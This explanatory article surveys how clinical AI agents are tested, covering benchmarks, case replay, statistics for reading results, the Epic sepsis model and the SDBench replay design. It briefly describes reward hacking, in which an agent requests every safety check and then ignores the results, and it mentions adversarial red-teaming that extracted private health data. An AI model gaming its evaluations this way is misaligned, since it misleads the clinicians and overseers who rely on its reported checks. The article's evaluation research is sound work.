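# Testing healthcare AI agents before real-world use: case-based validation, prospective studies and staged deployment

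## Clinical AI agents and the ways they are tested

A clinical AI agent is an AI system that pursues a care task over several steps, choosing its own questions, tool calls or actions. Most such agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can hold a conversation and write instructions for other software. Developers add tools, standing instructions and often some form of memory to this model, which is called the base model. Some agents now interview patients, search records, order tests, draft treatment plans and renew prescriptions. A mistake in any of these tasks can injure someone, so researchers and hospitals test agents before and during their use with patients. The tests range from scoring an agent on old cases to randomised trials, and they differ a good deal in what they can establish.

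### What makes a system an agent

Earlier medical AI mostly did one task at a time. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, describe the usual arrangement, in which someone opened a scan, the software produced a number, and the radiologist decided whether to believe it. Such a program is a classifier, which takes one image and returns one label. A chatbot that answers a single medical question is more flexible, but it also stops after one answer.

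An agent carries on. In a design from the Mayo Clinic that Yi and colleagues discuss, the system finds bleeding inside the skull on a trauma scan, fetches the patient's blood-clotting results, notes that the blood is clotting too slowly, and puts both findings into a report that recommends a neurosurgeon. Looking up the clotting test was a step the system chose because of what it had just seen. (The design was a proof of concept, with no prospective validation.)

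Researchers disagree about which systems count as agents. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, include any healthcare system with at least one of four properties: steps whose results influence later steps, calls to outside tools or databases, memory kept between steps, or several modules that divide the work. An October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, uses a stricter definition that requires an explicit goal, planning, and adjustment of later actions to earlier results. Under this definition, a chain of model calls or the use of tools is not enough. The definition chosen affects every count of "agent studies". In a review of brain imaging cited by Yi and colleagues, only nine of 230 screened records met a strict definition, and about 30% of the screened papers were labelled "agentic" although they described conventional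 image models.

### One episode, and where harm can enter

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called MIRA on more than 500 past emergency cases from a research database of hospital records. MIRA worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a record system where an agent's actions can't affect patients. A second program played the patient and answered only from the written history of the case.

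The agent starts by questioning the patient, and it can cause harm if it fails to ask a necessary question or misreads an answer. MIRA's lists of the drugs patients took at home contained 95.2% of those on the hospital's own lists, so about one drug in twenty was missing. If an agent doesn't know that a patient takes a blood thinner, it cannot allow for the drug before an operation.

The agent then reads the record and asks for the physical examination findings. Some of the risks at this step are also found in ordinary software. Xu and colleagues list invalid calls to other programs and failed data retrieval among the documented errors of workflow agents. An agent may also mistake an empty result for a normal one.

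MIRA ordered about 51% of the blood values that the hospital had measured, against 28% for a group of board-certified physicians working through a subset of the same cases. Neither figure is right or wrong in itself, because leaving out a test may mean missing a disease, while a needless test takes time and blood, or exposes the patient to radiation if it is a scan.

The agent then uses the results to make a diagnosis and propose treatment. MIRA was correct in 146 of 148 appendicitis cases but in only 72% of pneumonia cases. A physician checked 468 of its prescriptions and found that 15 gave the wrong route (the way a drug enters the body).

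Finally, the agent acts or escalates the case to a human clinician. In the appendicitis cases, MIRA requested surgery, adjusted the drugs around the operation and recommended admission. An agent can do harm at this point by acting when it should have escalated, or by escalating so often that clinicians stop reviewing the cases closely.

The main difference from a classifier is that these steps depend on one another. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, warn that an agent's errors can cascade through later actions before a human intervenes. For example, the missing blood thinner in the first step becomes a bleeding risk in the last. An error can also persist after the episode if the agent writes it into the record. One participant in the interview study *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) expected that unsupervised entries to patient histories would, over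 enough patients, lead to "terrible mistakes". A test that marks only the final diagnosis would miss many of these errors, so *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls for evaluation of the whole path of decisions and actions.

### Degrees of independence

Whether a system is an agent does not depend on how much it may do without a human. Ardic (2026) describes human oversight as a safeguard for deployment rather than a capability of the system. A hospital could run the same software with a doctor approving every order or with no doctor involved.

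Four degrees of independence are enough for most purposes. An agent informs when it summarises a chart or explains a result. It recommends when it names a course of action or drafts an order that a clinician must sign. It acts under supervision when it can place orders or change records itself, but a person or a fixed rule must clear the sensitive steps. It acts alone when it completes the task without any approval. Xu and colleagues use a similar scale and attach minimum controls to each level. For agents that act alone, these include a narrow set of permitted tasks, real-time monitoring, an immediate stop mechanism and a full log of actions. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a risk grid that the US Food and Drug Administration put up for discussion in August 2026, with independence on one axis and the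 consequences of a wrong output on the other.

Published autonomy scales differ on which distinction matters most. The viewpoint article *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* treats the distinction between recommending and executing as critical. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, focuses on human review. It calls an agent autonomous if it analyses a patient's data without a clinician's input at the time, if someone is meant to act on its output, and if no mandatory review takes place between output and action. An app that tells a patient at home that chest pain can wait until Monday executes nothing, so it sits on the lowest level of a scale based on execution, yet it meets all three conditions for autonomy. The review criterion seems the better guide to safety, since the patient's protection depends on someone being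 in a position to catch the error.

Most agents so far sit low on these scales. Xu and colleagues place diagnostic agents at suggesting or drafting, and no field in their survey typically goes beyond supervised action. Medicine does have experience with one particular kind of machine that acts alone. In *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, Rokach (2026) found 184 trials of semi-autonomous systems among 8,532 registered trials of medical AI, and 125 of them concerned automatic control of blood sugar in diabetes. Such a controller steers one continuously measured quantity towards a target, whereas an agent in an emergency department has no single measurement to guide it.

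### The study designs

The designs below are ordered roughly from the safest for patients to the most informative about care. A retrospective benchmark is a fixed set of past cases or questions with known answers. Case replay takes an agent through a real past case step by step and releases recorded findings only when the agent requests them. In a simulated consultation, a program or a standardised patient (a trained actor with a scripted illness) plays the patient. Silent running, also called shadow mode, means operating a system on live cases while hiding its output from staff and patients. A feasibility study tests whether a system is usable at all under close supervision. It is a small prospective study, meaning that researchers fix the protocol before collecting data from new patients. Staged release is deployment in which human review is reduced in steps as results accumulate.

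| Design | Is the patient real? | Does the output affect care? | Is there a comparison group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective benchmark | No; exam questions or stored data | No | Sometimes; doctors or other systems answer the same items |
| Case replay | A real past patient, present only as a record | No | Often; doctors work through the same cases |
| Simulated consultation | No; an actor or a program | No | Often; doctors see the same simulated patients |
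| Silent running | Yes | No | No separate group; the clinicians' own decisions serve as a check |
| Feasibility study | Yes | Yes, under close supervision | Usually not |
| Randomised trial | Yes | Yes | Yes, formed by chance |
| Staged release | Yes | Yes, with less review at each stage | Usually not; earlier stages serve as a baseline |

Studies often use methods from more than one row of the table. The MIRA study combined case replay with a simulated conversation. It also had a comparison group of physicians, who worked through 311 of the cases with the same tools and the same artificial patient. It still belongs in the upper half of the table because no real patient took part and no order reached a ward.

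### Reading the numbers

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly identifies. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly rules out. Ferber and colleagues tested a modified MIRA on 40 constructed cases of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Half the patients needed admission and half could go home. The system admitted all 20 who needed it, a sensitivity of 100%. It sent home 14 of the other 20 and admitted six unnecessarily, a specificity of 70%. The two figures need to be read together because a system that admitted everybody would also have a sensitivity of 100%.

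An alarm's usefulness also depends on how common the problem is. Yi and colleagues cite a test in which the language model GPT-4 checked radiology reports for significant errors with a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 92%, and they put the usual error rate for these reports at 3 to 5%. If 40 in 1,000 reports were faulty, a checker with those figures would flag about 33 of them along with about 77 sound reports, so about seven in ten alarms would be false.

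A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a result. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals they calculated would contain the true value. MIRA's specificity of 70% for pulmonary embolism has a wide interval, from 43% to 94%, because it is based on only 20 patients.

Trials often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In a 2026 trial from Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and in 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not. Those counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly worse with the language model. The published ratio is 0.77, slightly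 better with the language model, because a statistical model adjusted it for other factors. Its interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, so the trial did not show a difference in either direction.

The last idea is the rule of three, which gives an upper bound on the rate of an error that did not occur in testing. Suppose an agent makes no serious error in *n* independent cases. If its true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so the upper 95% bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*.

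A physician who reviewed MIRA's output for 56 patients found no severe drug interactions, but by the rule of three this is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/56, or about 5%. MIRA also missed none of the 38 necessary admissions for pulmonary embolism and pneumonia, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate at about 8%. A larger sample lowers the bound if its cases are independent. Ferber and colleagues found that the artificial patient never revealed its diagnosis in 933 conversations, and they report an interval of 0 to 0.4%. But the conversations came from 311 cases, each used three times, and if only the 311 cases are counted as independent, the bound rises to about 1%. To rule out an error rate above one in 1,000, a study needs about 3,000 independent cases without an error.

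### Where the evidence lies

The most complete count of agent studies by setting comes from Xu and colleagues, who searched five databases up to 21 October 2025 and included 223 studies. They classified 103 as benchmarks, 38 as simulations and 30 as offline tests on retrospective data from real clinical records. Six were pilot deployments, with limited, closely supervised use in a clinic. Another six were prospective studies, which they define as evaluations that follow a predefined protocol in live clinical settings, where the output may affect care. In total, 12 of 183 classifications, under 7%, involved an agent used in a clinic.

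The count is rough, though its flaws don't change the overall picture much. The five figures sum to 183, and a few studies appear under two headings, so at least 40 of the 223 studies have no setting. The survey also has no separate category for silent running. The prospective group may be too broad. Judging by their titles, one of its six studies is a case study of estimating heart rate from an optical pulse sensor, and another is a feasibility study of automated radiotherapy planning that also appears among the benchmarks.

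Other reviews, using other definitions, reach similar conclusions. One cited by Yi and colleagues found 20 peer-reviewed studies of clinical agents, none of which was a multi-centre prospective trial. Xu, Ko and Kvedar graded 29 agents, many of them commercial products, on a four-level scale of evidence. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation, and nine had early observational, simulated or laboratory results. None had reached the top two levels, which require a prospective comparison in clinical work or a trial with outcomes that matter to patients. The pattern extends to medical AI more broadly. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) reports on a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, of which nearly half used exam-style questions and 5% used real patient data.

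Trial registers show a larger share of studies in actual care than publications do, partly because researchers seldom register benchmark experiments as clinical trials. Rokach sorted 8,532 registered studies with the help of language models and found that 38% were retrospective validation, 21% were silent running, and 39% (3,368) tested decision support in actual care. These studies cover all medical AI, and many are still recruiting. The survey by Xu and colleagues is the better guide to agents, although its search is now more than a year old. Studies with patients have appeared since, but Ardic's November 2026 review of the field still found mostly technical validation, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care.

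## Why results on stored records cannot establish safety

A high score on stored material, such as exam questions, published case reports or old hospital records, cannot establish that an agent is safe, for six reasons. Some are problems with the test questions, and better questions would help. Others arise because a stored case has already happened, and writing the test more carefully cannot remove them.

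### Leaked questions and scores near the ceiling

Developers train language models on text from the web, which also contains the best-known medical benchmarks. A model trained on the questions and answers can score well by recalling them, a problem known as contamination. The risk is especially high for MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, cite a check that detected 99.21% of MedQA's test questions in an open collection of training text.

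How much this inflates scores is less clear. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark built from recent case reports, with updates planned twice a year. GPT-5 got up to 45.0% of cases right when the reports predated the end of its training data, and nearly 10 percentage points fewer when they came later. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found a smaller effect. Of 38 models, 32 did worse on newer cases, but the largest drop was about 4%. This somewhat understates the gap, because the newer cases were compared with the full set, which included them. Newer cases may also require newer medical knowledge, so memorization may not explain the whole drop in either study. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026), models did as well on newly written questions as on published ones.

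Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested for leakage more directly by showing twelve models only the answer choices and asking them to reconstruct the hidden question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and every model was more accurate on the questions it could reconstruct, by 7.4 points on average. But most of each model's correct answers were to questions it could not reconstruct, so leakage seems to raise scores somewhat without explaining why they are high.

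Saturation is harder to fix. Cirkel and colleagues worked with the German examination authority and used 7,485 restricted official questions, although questions from these exams have also reached study platforms. On the questions without images, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.6% of the first exam and 98.9% of the second correctly, while students averaged 71% and 75%. When scores are this close to 100%, a gain of another half-point could reflect better medical ability or a closer fit to the answer key. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, add that developers can tune models to any well-known test, and the score then partly measures that tuning.

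### Cues that clinics do not supply

Multiple-choice questions give a model the correct answer among the options, which it would not have with a real patient. When Nananukul and Kejriwal gave the twelve models the same 2,576 questions without the choices, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models with special medical training had the largest drops, of 40.0 and 37.6 points. Some of the decline may come from the questions themselves, since a question written for four options can have several defensible answers without them, but this probably doesn't explain the whole 31-point drop.

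Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct choice in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer in 68 questions. The medical reasoning needed was much the same as before, yet accuracy fell for all six models. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, fell from 93% to 84%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. The sample is small and the models are now old. The two reasoning models lost the least accuracy, so current systems may well lose less too.

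Questions that depend on an image give a cleaner test, because a model should do no better than chance without the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 scored 66% with the image and 38% without it, while guessing among the five options would give 20%. When the team replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, so the familiar wrong options had been helping it identify the right answer.

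GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images, mostly because it refused to answer. A clinician would want a system that has not seen the scan to refuse, but the benchmark counted refusals as failures, so an agent tuned to raise such a score would learn to guess.

Pan and colleagues had an attacking program alter MedQA questions for up to five rounds, for instance by adding distracting stories or misleading hints. About 94% of previously correct answers became wrong. Because the program searched for failures, this figure does not estimate how often a model would fail in ordinary use, but it does show that a correct answer to the original question gives little assurance that the model will answer a messier version correctly.

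### Records that clinicians have already sorted

By the time a case reaches a benchmark, a clinician has decided which complaints mattered, examined the patient and chosen the tests. Case reports are filtered further, because their writers know the outcome and select details accordingly. An agent tested on these records is given the results of work that it would largely have to do itself with a real patient.

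Researchers can estimate how much the sorting contributes by withholding information from a model. *MedClarify* (2026) describes an experiment that hid one category of finding at a time from a diagnostic model. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results and by 16.6 without imaging, but by 7.2 without symptoms. The largest drops came from hiding findings that exist only because somebody ordered a test. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a mid-sized Qwen model got 86% of one set of cases right when given the full description, but 58% when given limited information and no chance to ask for more.

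Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 cases that unfolded in stages. The models did best on the final diagnosis, when they had most of the findings. They did worst on the differential diagnosis, the early list of conditions that could explain the patient's complaint, where failure rates often exceeded 80%. The test was harsh on the models, because they earned credit only for naming every correct option and no wrong one, and the team left optional reasoning settings off. The gap between the early and late stages matters more than the failure rate itself, because the early stage is when an agent decides what to look for.

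Models show the same sensitivity when tested on real hospital records. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a study by Hager and colleagues of 2,400 patient cases, in which the amount of information and even its order affected the models' performance. A benchmark that supplies all the information in a sensible order does not test for this weakness.

### Tests nobody ordered and treatments nobody gave

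A record contains the results of the tests clinicians ordered and the outcome of the treatment they gave. If an agent chooses a different test or treatment, the record does not show what would have happened. These missing results are called counterfactuals.

In a hypothetical case, a patient suddenly became breathless. The doctor ordered a chest scan, saw a clot in the lung and gave a blood thinner, and the patient recovered.

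```
Sudden breathlessness
|
+-- Chest scan -------------------- recorded: clot in the lung
|     +-- blood thinner ----------- recorded: patient recovers
|     +-- clot-dissolving drug ---- outcome unknown
|
+-- Blood test first -------------- result unknown
      +-- if high, chest scan ----- outcome unknown
      +-- if low, send home ------- outcome unknown
```

Only one of the four paths has a known outcome. An agent that starts with the blood test might spare the patient a dose of radiation, or it might send home someone with a clot. If a scorer marks every departure from the doctor's path as an error, the score measures how closely the agent imitates the doctor, but if the scorer accepts any reasonable departure, there is no outcome to check it against. Longer cases make the problem much worse, because two options at each of 20 steps make more than a million paths, and each patient's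 record covers one.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models on partial descriptions of 50 synthetic patients. Each model could decide on a diagnosis, ask for one more finding, or defer to a clinician. When the models had received everything in the file, Qwen still asked for more in 50% of cases, Gemini in 6% and GPT in 2%. Yang and Wu recorded these as unfulfillable requests. Some may have been pointless and others may have been what a careful doctor would do, but the files contained no further findings that could be used to tell them apart.

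Statisticians have a partial remedy called off-policy evaluation. It estimates how a new decision rule would have performed from records produced under an old one. The simplest version gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled what the agent would have chosen:

estimated average outcome = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = ∏ₜ π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) / *b*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

*Y*ᵢ is the outcome of patient *i*, and *n* is the number of patients. For each step *t*, π is the probability that the agent would take the recorded action *a*ₜ given the patient's history *h*ₜ, and *b* is the probability that the clinicians would take it. The patient's weight is the product of the ratios π/*b* over all steps.

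Suppose doctors saw 1,000 similar pneumonia patients, admitted 900 and sent 100 home, and two of those sent home died. Suppose also that an agent would have sent all 1,000 home. The admitted patients get a weight of 0 because the agent would not have admitted them. Those sent home get a weight of 10, which is the agent's probability of sending a patient home (1) divided by the doctors' (0.1). The estimated death rate under the agent is 10 × 2/1,000, or 2%.

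This method works only if clinicians sometimes did what the agent would do in patients with the same history, a condition called overlap. If they had admitted all 1,000 patients, no formula could estimate the death rate at home. The method also assumes that the record contains every factor that influenced both the clinicians' choices and the outcome. If they sent home the patients who looked well and didn't record that reason, 2% would be too low an estimate of the death rate at home for the other 900.

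The overlap between the agent's decisions and those in the records shrinks as episodes get longer. If clinicians would agree with the agent 80% of the time at each step, the chance of a complete match over 20 steps is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, which leaves about 115 of 10,000 records. More elaborate methods use a statistical model to predict what would have happened in the missing cases, which makes the estimate steadier but replaces observations with predictions. Off-policy evaluation therefore suits an agent that departs from usual practice at one or two common decisions. It is of little use for an agent that departs from it throughout, especially for assessing rare harms.

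### Errors over many steps

An agent that rarely errs on single questions can still make errors in many of its multi-step episodes. If an agent errs at 2% of its steps, and its errors are independent, it has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of completing 20 steps without an error, so about one episode in three contains at least one. For 99% of 20-step episodes to be error-free, the error rate per step would have to fall to about one in 2,000.

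Real errors are seldom independent. With the same average of 2% per step, the share of clean episodes could be as low as 60%, if no episode had more than one error, or as high as 98%, if all the errors fell in the same few episodes. Errors tend to cluster in confusing cases, so the true share is probably above the 67% expected with independent errors, but the episodes that go wrong are then much worse. An early error can also cause later ones, as with the missed blood thinner. These later errors don't change the share of clean episodes, because the episode already contained an error, but they increase the harm.

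Self-correction lowers the effective error rate. If the agent notices and reverses half of its errors in time, the rate falls to 1%, and about 82% of 20-step episodes end without an uncorrected error. If it reverses four in five, the share rises to about 92%. The correction has to come before any irreversible step, such as giving a drug.

A common design has a second model check the first, which helps only when the two make different mistakes. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, all twelve models missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions. If the models had made errors independently at their individual rates, there would have been no questions that all twelve missed. Some of those questions may have faulty answer keys, but the genetics study also found that models from different families gave the same wrong answers to its hardest questions.

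Most benchmarks hide how errors compound because they give the model correct information after each answer. In *LiveClin*, a case has 4.7 linked questions on average, and a later question may begin by stating the confirmed diagnosis, whatever the model answered earlier. A wrong diagnosis then loses a mark but doesn't affect later questions. Even so, the best of 26 models answered every question correctly in only 35.7% of cases, which corresponds to about 80% accuracy per question if errors are independent. In a hospital, an agent that made a wrong diagnosis would base its treatment plan on it unless someone intervened.

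### The agent changes what people do

A stored case does not react to the system under test. In a hospital, an alert can send a nurse to the bedside, and a confidently worded draft can stop a doctor from looking further. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) lists automation bias (people's tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice), alert burden and feedback loops among the failures that may appear only once a system is in use. Its search, which ran to February 2026, found only 18 empirical studies of what happens to clinical AI after development, and not all of them observed a system in live use.

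The Epic Sepsis Model shows how a model validated on stored records can go wrong in hospital use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US company that sells electronic record systems, released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was a prediction model, much simpler than an agent. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters.

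In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of 38,455 hospitalisations. They measured the model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5. Epic, the model's developer, had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. According to Patient Safety Solutions' summary, the model raised alerts on 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of alerts were correct.

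Epic and the University of Michigan researchers had defined sepsis differently. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic used billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise to be useful in care. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points to another likely cause of the gap in results: the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. A model that picks up this suspicion appears to predict sepsis when tested on stored records, but on a ward it alerts doctors to something they have already acted on.

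Later studies supported the Michigan result on average, but performance varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. A meta-analysis published in March 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, reported a pooled AUC of 0.65.

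Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it prospectively on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. Its AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, and the threshold needed ranged from a score of 14 to 37 depending on the site. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

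Even this prospective test could not fully separate the model's accuracy from the effects of its alerts, because the second version was sending live alerts while Wong and colleagues collected their data. Their definition of sepsis required, among other things, that a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert prompts clinicians to do both. An alert could therefore help a patient meet the definition, and so be counted as correct. It could also lead to treatment that prevented sepsis, and so be counted as a false alarm. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the launch, which suggests that the net effect on the count was small. An agent that orders the culture itself would far more strongly influence the data that evaluators later use to judge it.

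### What benchmarks do well

The Michigan study also relied on stored records from past patients, and these were enough to show that a widely used tool performed poorly. Epic's larger set of stored records had not established that the tool performed well. Benchmarks are a sensible first filter because failure on an easy test is strong evidence against a system, but passing one does not resolve any of the problems above.

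Benchmarks are also cheap to run. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran twelve models on 3,076 questions each for about $61 in total. Writing a good benchmark costs more. Physicians spent 1,772 hours checking the questions for *LiveClin*, at a cost of about $42,000. But once a benchmark exists, anyone can rerun it on the same items after every model update, which no clinical study allows. A hospital whose supplier replaces the base model every few months needs a check of this kind.

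Offline tests can also include situations that no ethics committee would allow with patients. Gu and colleagues swapped the images in 40 questions so that a different answer became correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. Researchers could not run this test by putting the wrong scans in real patients' files. Pan and colleagues tried to make models reveal private health information and succeeded in 86% of scenarios. Some dangerous situations are also so rare that a trial might never include one, but a test designer can write many such cases quickly.

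### Scoring the whole path

In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, a perspective article published in *PLOS Medicine* in July 2026, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues argue that evaluators should score an agent's whole sequence of decisions in three respects. Action appropriateness means choosing sensible actions at the right time. Process safety means avoiding dangerous steps, such as recommending a treatment without checking whether the patient can tolerate it. Resource stewardship means avoiding needless tests, referrals and costs. Because good doctors work in different ways, they recommend that panels of experts define an acceptable range of practice rather than a single correct path. They don't test a benchmark of this kind.

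The proposals would help most with exam cues and compounding errors. The agent would have to choose its next action without a list of options, and scoring the whole path would reveal a skipped safety check even when the final diagnosis is right. The agent would also have to gather its own information, which would reduce the sorting problem but not remove it where the findings or reference paths come from past care, because clinicians chose those too.

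Judging an agent against a range of acceptable practice only partly makes up for missing counterfactuals. An evaluator can accept the blood test in the breathless patient's case even though the doctor went straight to the scan, but still doesn't know what the test would have shown or whether the patient would have lived. A simulated patient can supply a result, but that result is only as reliable as the simulator.

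The benchmarks would eventually become contaminated and saturated too. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want panels to update them as practice changes, which would slow both problems, but published reference paths can leak into training data just as exam questions do. The researchers also warn of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without becoming more useful. For example, an agent could learn to request every safety check on the list and then ignore the results.

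The proposals barely address how agents affect people. An agent's order may be appropriate, safe and economical on paper, but a tired nurse may still carry it out for the wrong patient. A doctor may also stop examining patients whom the agent has already assessed. Researchers can observe such effects only where staff and patients are present.

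## Validation by replaying real patient cases

In case replay, the agent has to ask for findings, so it gets less help than it would from a finished case summary. A replay test is harder to build than a set of exam questions, because someone has to choose the cases, answer the agent's requests, and decide which answers count as right or dangerous.

### From hospital record to test case

The way researchers sample cases determines which patients a test can include. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) used 80 patients drawn at random from those admitted through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston over two weeks. If the breathless patient from the previous section, who had a clot in the lung, had been among those admitted, she would have had the same chance of selection as the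 others. But the sample leaves out everyone the emergency doctors sent home, including anyone they should have kept.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 hand-picked cases, ten from each of ten specialties. They come from 16,399 written consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. Of these, 4,356 were recent and had a specialist's reply. Three physicians picked 149 that had enough detail and mattered clinically. Specialists then reviewed the 149, and a single specialist's objection was enough to exclude a case. Reviewers also made small changes to 61% of cases, mostly to fill gaps or to remove practices specific to one hospital. Because the cases were selected and edited, a harm rate measured on them does not estimate the rate for Stanford's consultations as a whole.

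The most selective source is a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 consecutive cases from the series into a step-by-step test called SDBench and used it to evaluate Microsoft's diagnostic agent MAI-DxO. None of the patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the test can't show how often the agent would diagnose a disease in someone who has none.

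When researchers replay a case, they have to hide what was recorded after the point being tested. Brodeur and colleagues cut off each record at three points. At triage, the model received the patient's age, sex, complaint and vital signs, along with the nurse's note. At the second point, it received the emergency doctor's findings, scans and laboratory results, and at the third, the admitting team's notes.

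The records shown to the model at each moment still included some of the clinicians' conclusions. The triage data included a presumptive diagnosis, the emergency notes included the doctor's reasoning, and the admission notes included an assessment and a plan. If the nurse had written "possible clot" for the breathless patient, the model would have read it. The physicians in the comparison read the same text, so this doesn't obviously favour either side. But part of the accuracy, especially at the later moments, is due to the clinicians who wrote the notes.

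In SDBench, the agent must request information about the patient, which the model in Brodeur and colleagues' study could not do. A second language model, called the Gatekeeper, responds using the full case file. For example, it would look up the examination findings if the agent requested information about leg swelling, but it would not return results for "blood work" until the agent named a test. The Gatekeeper also does not interpret results or comment on possible diagnoses.

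Replaying a case becomes difficult when the agent orders a test that nobody ran, such as a blood test that the breathless patient's doctor skipped. In pilot studies, Nori and colleagues had the Gatekeeper reply that such results were not available. They noticed that this reply showed the agent it had departed from the published case, and so discouraged reasonable alternatives. They then had the Gatekeeper invent a result consistent with the rest of the case, without marking it as invented.

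Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, which included both real and invented findings. They flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none revealed the diagnosis. This is good evidence that the replies don't leak the diagnosis, but no reviewer could know what a missing test would have shown. Real test results are sometimes misleading, and the Gatekeeper probably generates too few misleading ones because it has access to the final diagnosis. If so, SDBench makes unusual tests look more useful than they would be in a hospital.

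Researchers also need a rule for setting the reference standard, the judgement against which they mark the agent's answer. In the Boston study, two physicians independently read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and then settled their disagreements in person. That method is far more careful than relying on billing codes, as Epic did for its sepsis model, but the resulting standard still depends on what the hospital looked for. If the breathless patient also had an early cancer that nobody tested for, an agent that suspected it would get no credit.

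The final step is grading the answers. The same two Boston physicians graded lists of up to five possible diagnoses without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They counted a list as correct if it contained the right diagnosis or something very close. When they tried to guess who had written a list, both answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time. SDBench is stricter and accepts only one final diagnosis. A language model grades it from 1 to 5, and a 4 counts as correct because treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians checked 112 of these grades and disagreed with five, mostly because they thought the model too strict.

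### Diagnoses, tests and costs

The Boston study tested o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024. *Science* published the final version, which included 76 patients, in April 2026. At triage, the model's list was correct for 67.1% of them, according to epocrates, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two physicians. The model was correct for nine more patients than the better physician.

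The model's lead over the better physician shrank as the patient record grew. In the earlier version of the study, which had 79 patients, the model was ahead by nine patients at triage, seven after the emergency doctor's assessment and three at admission. The model may be particularly good at considering many possibilities from little information. Everyone's answers may also have converged as the notes filled up with other doctors' conclusions.

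An average can hide poor performance in a particular group. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that the study did not analyse where the model fails. Its errors could be concentrated among older patients or people who don't speak English, and 76 patients would be too few to show whether they are.

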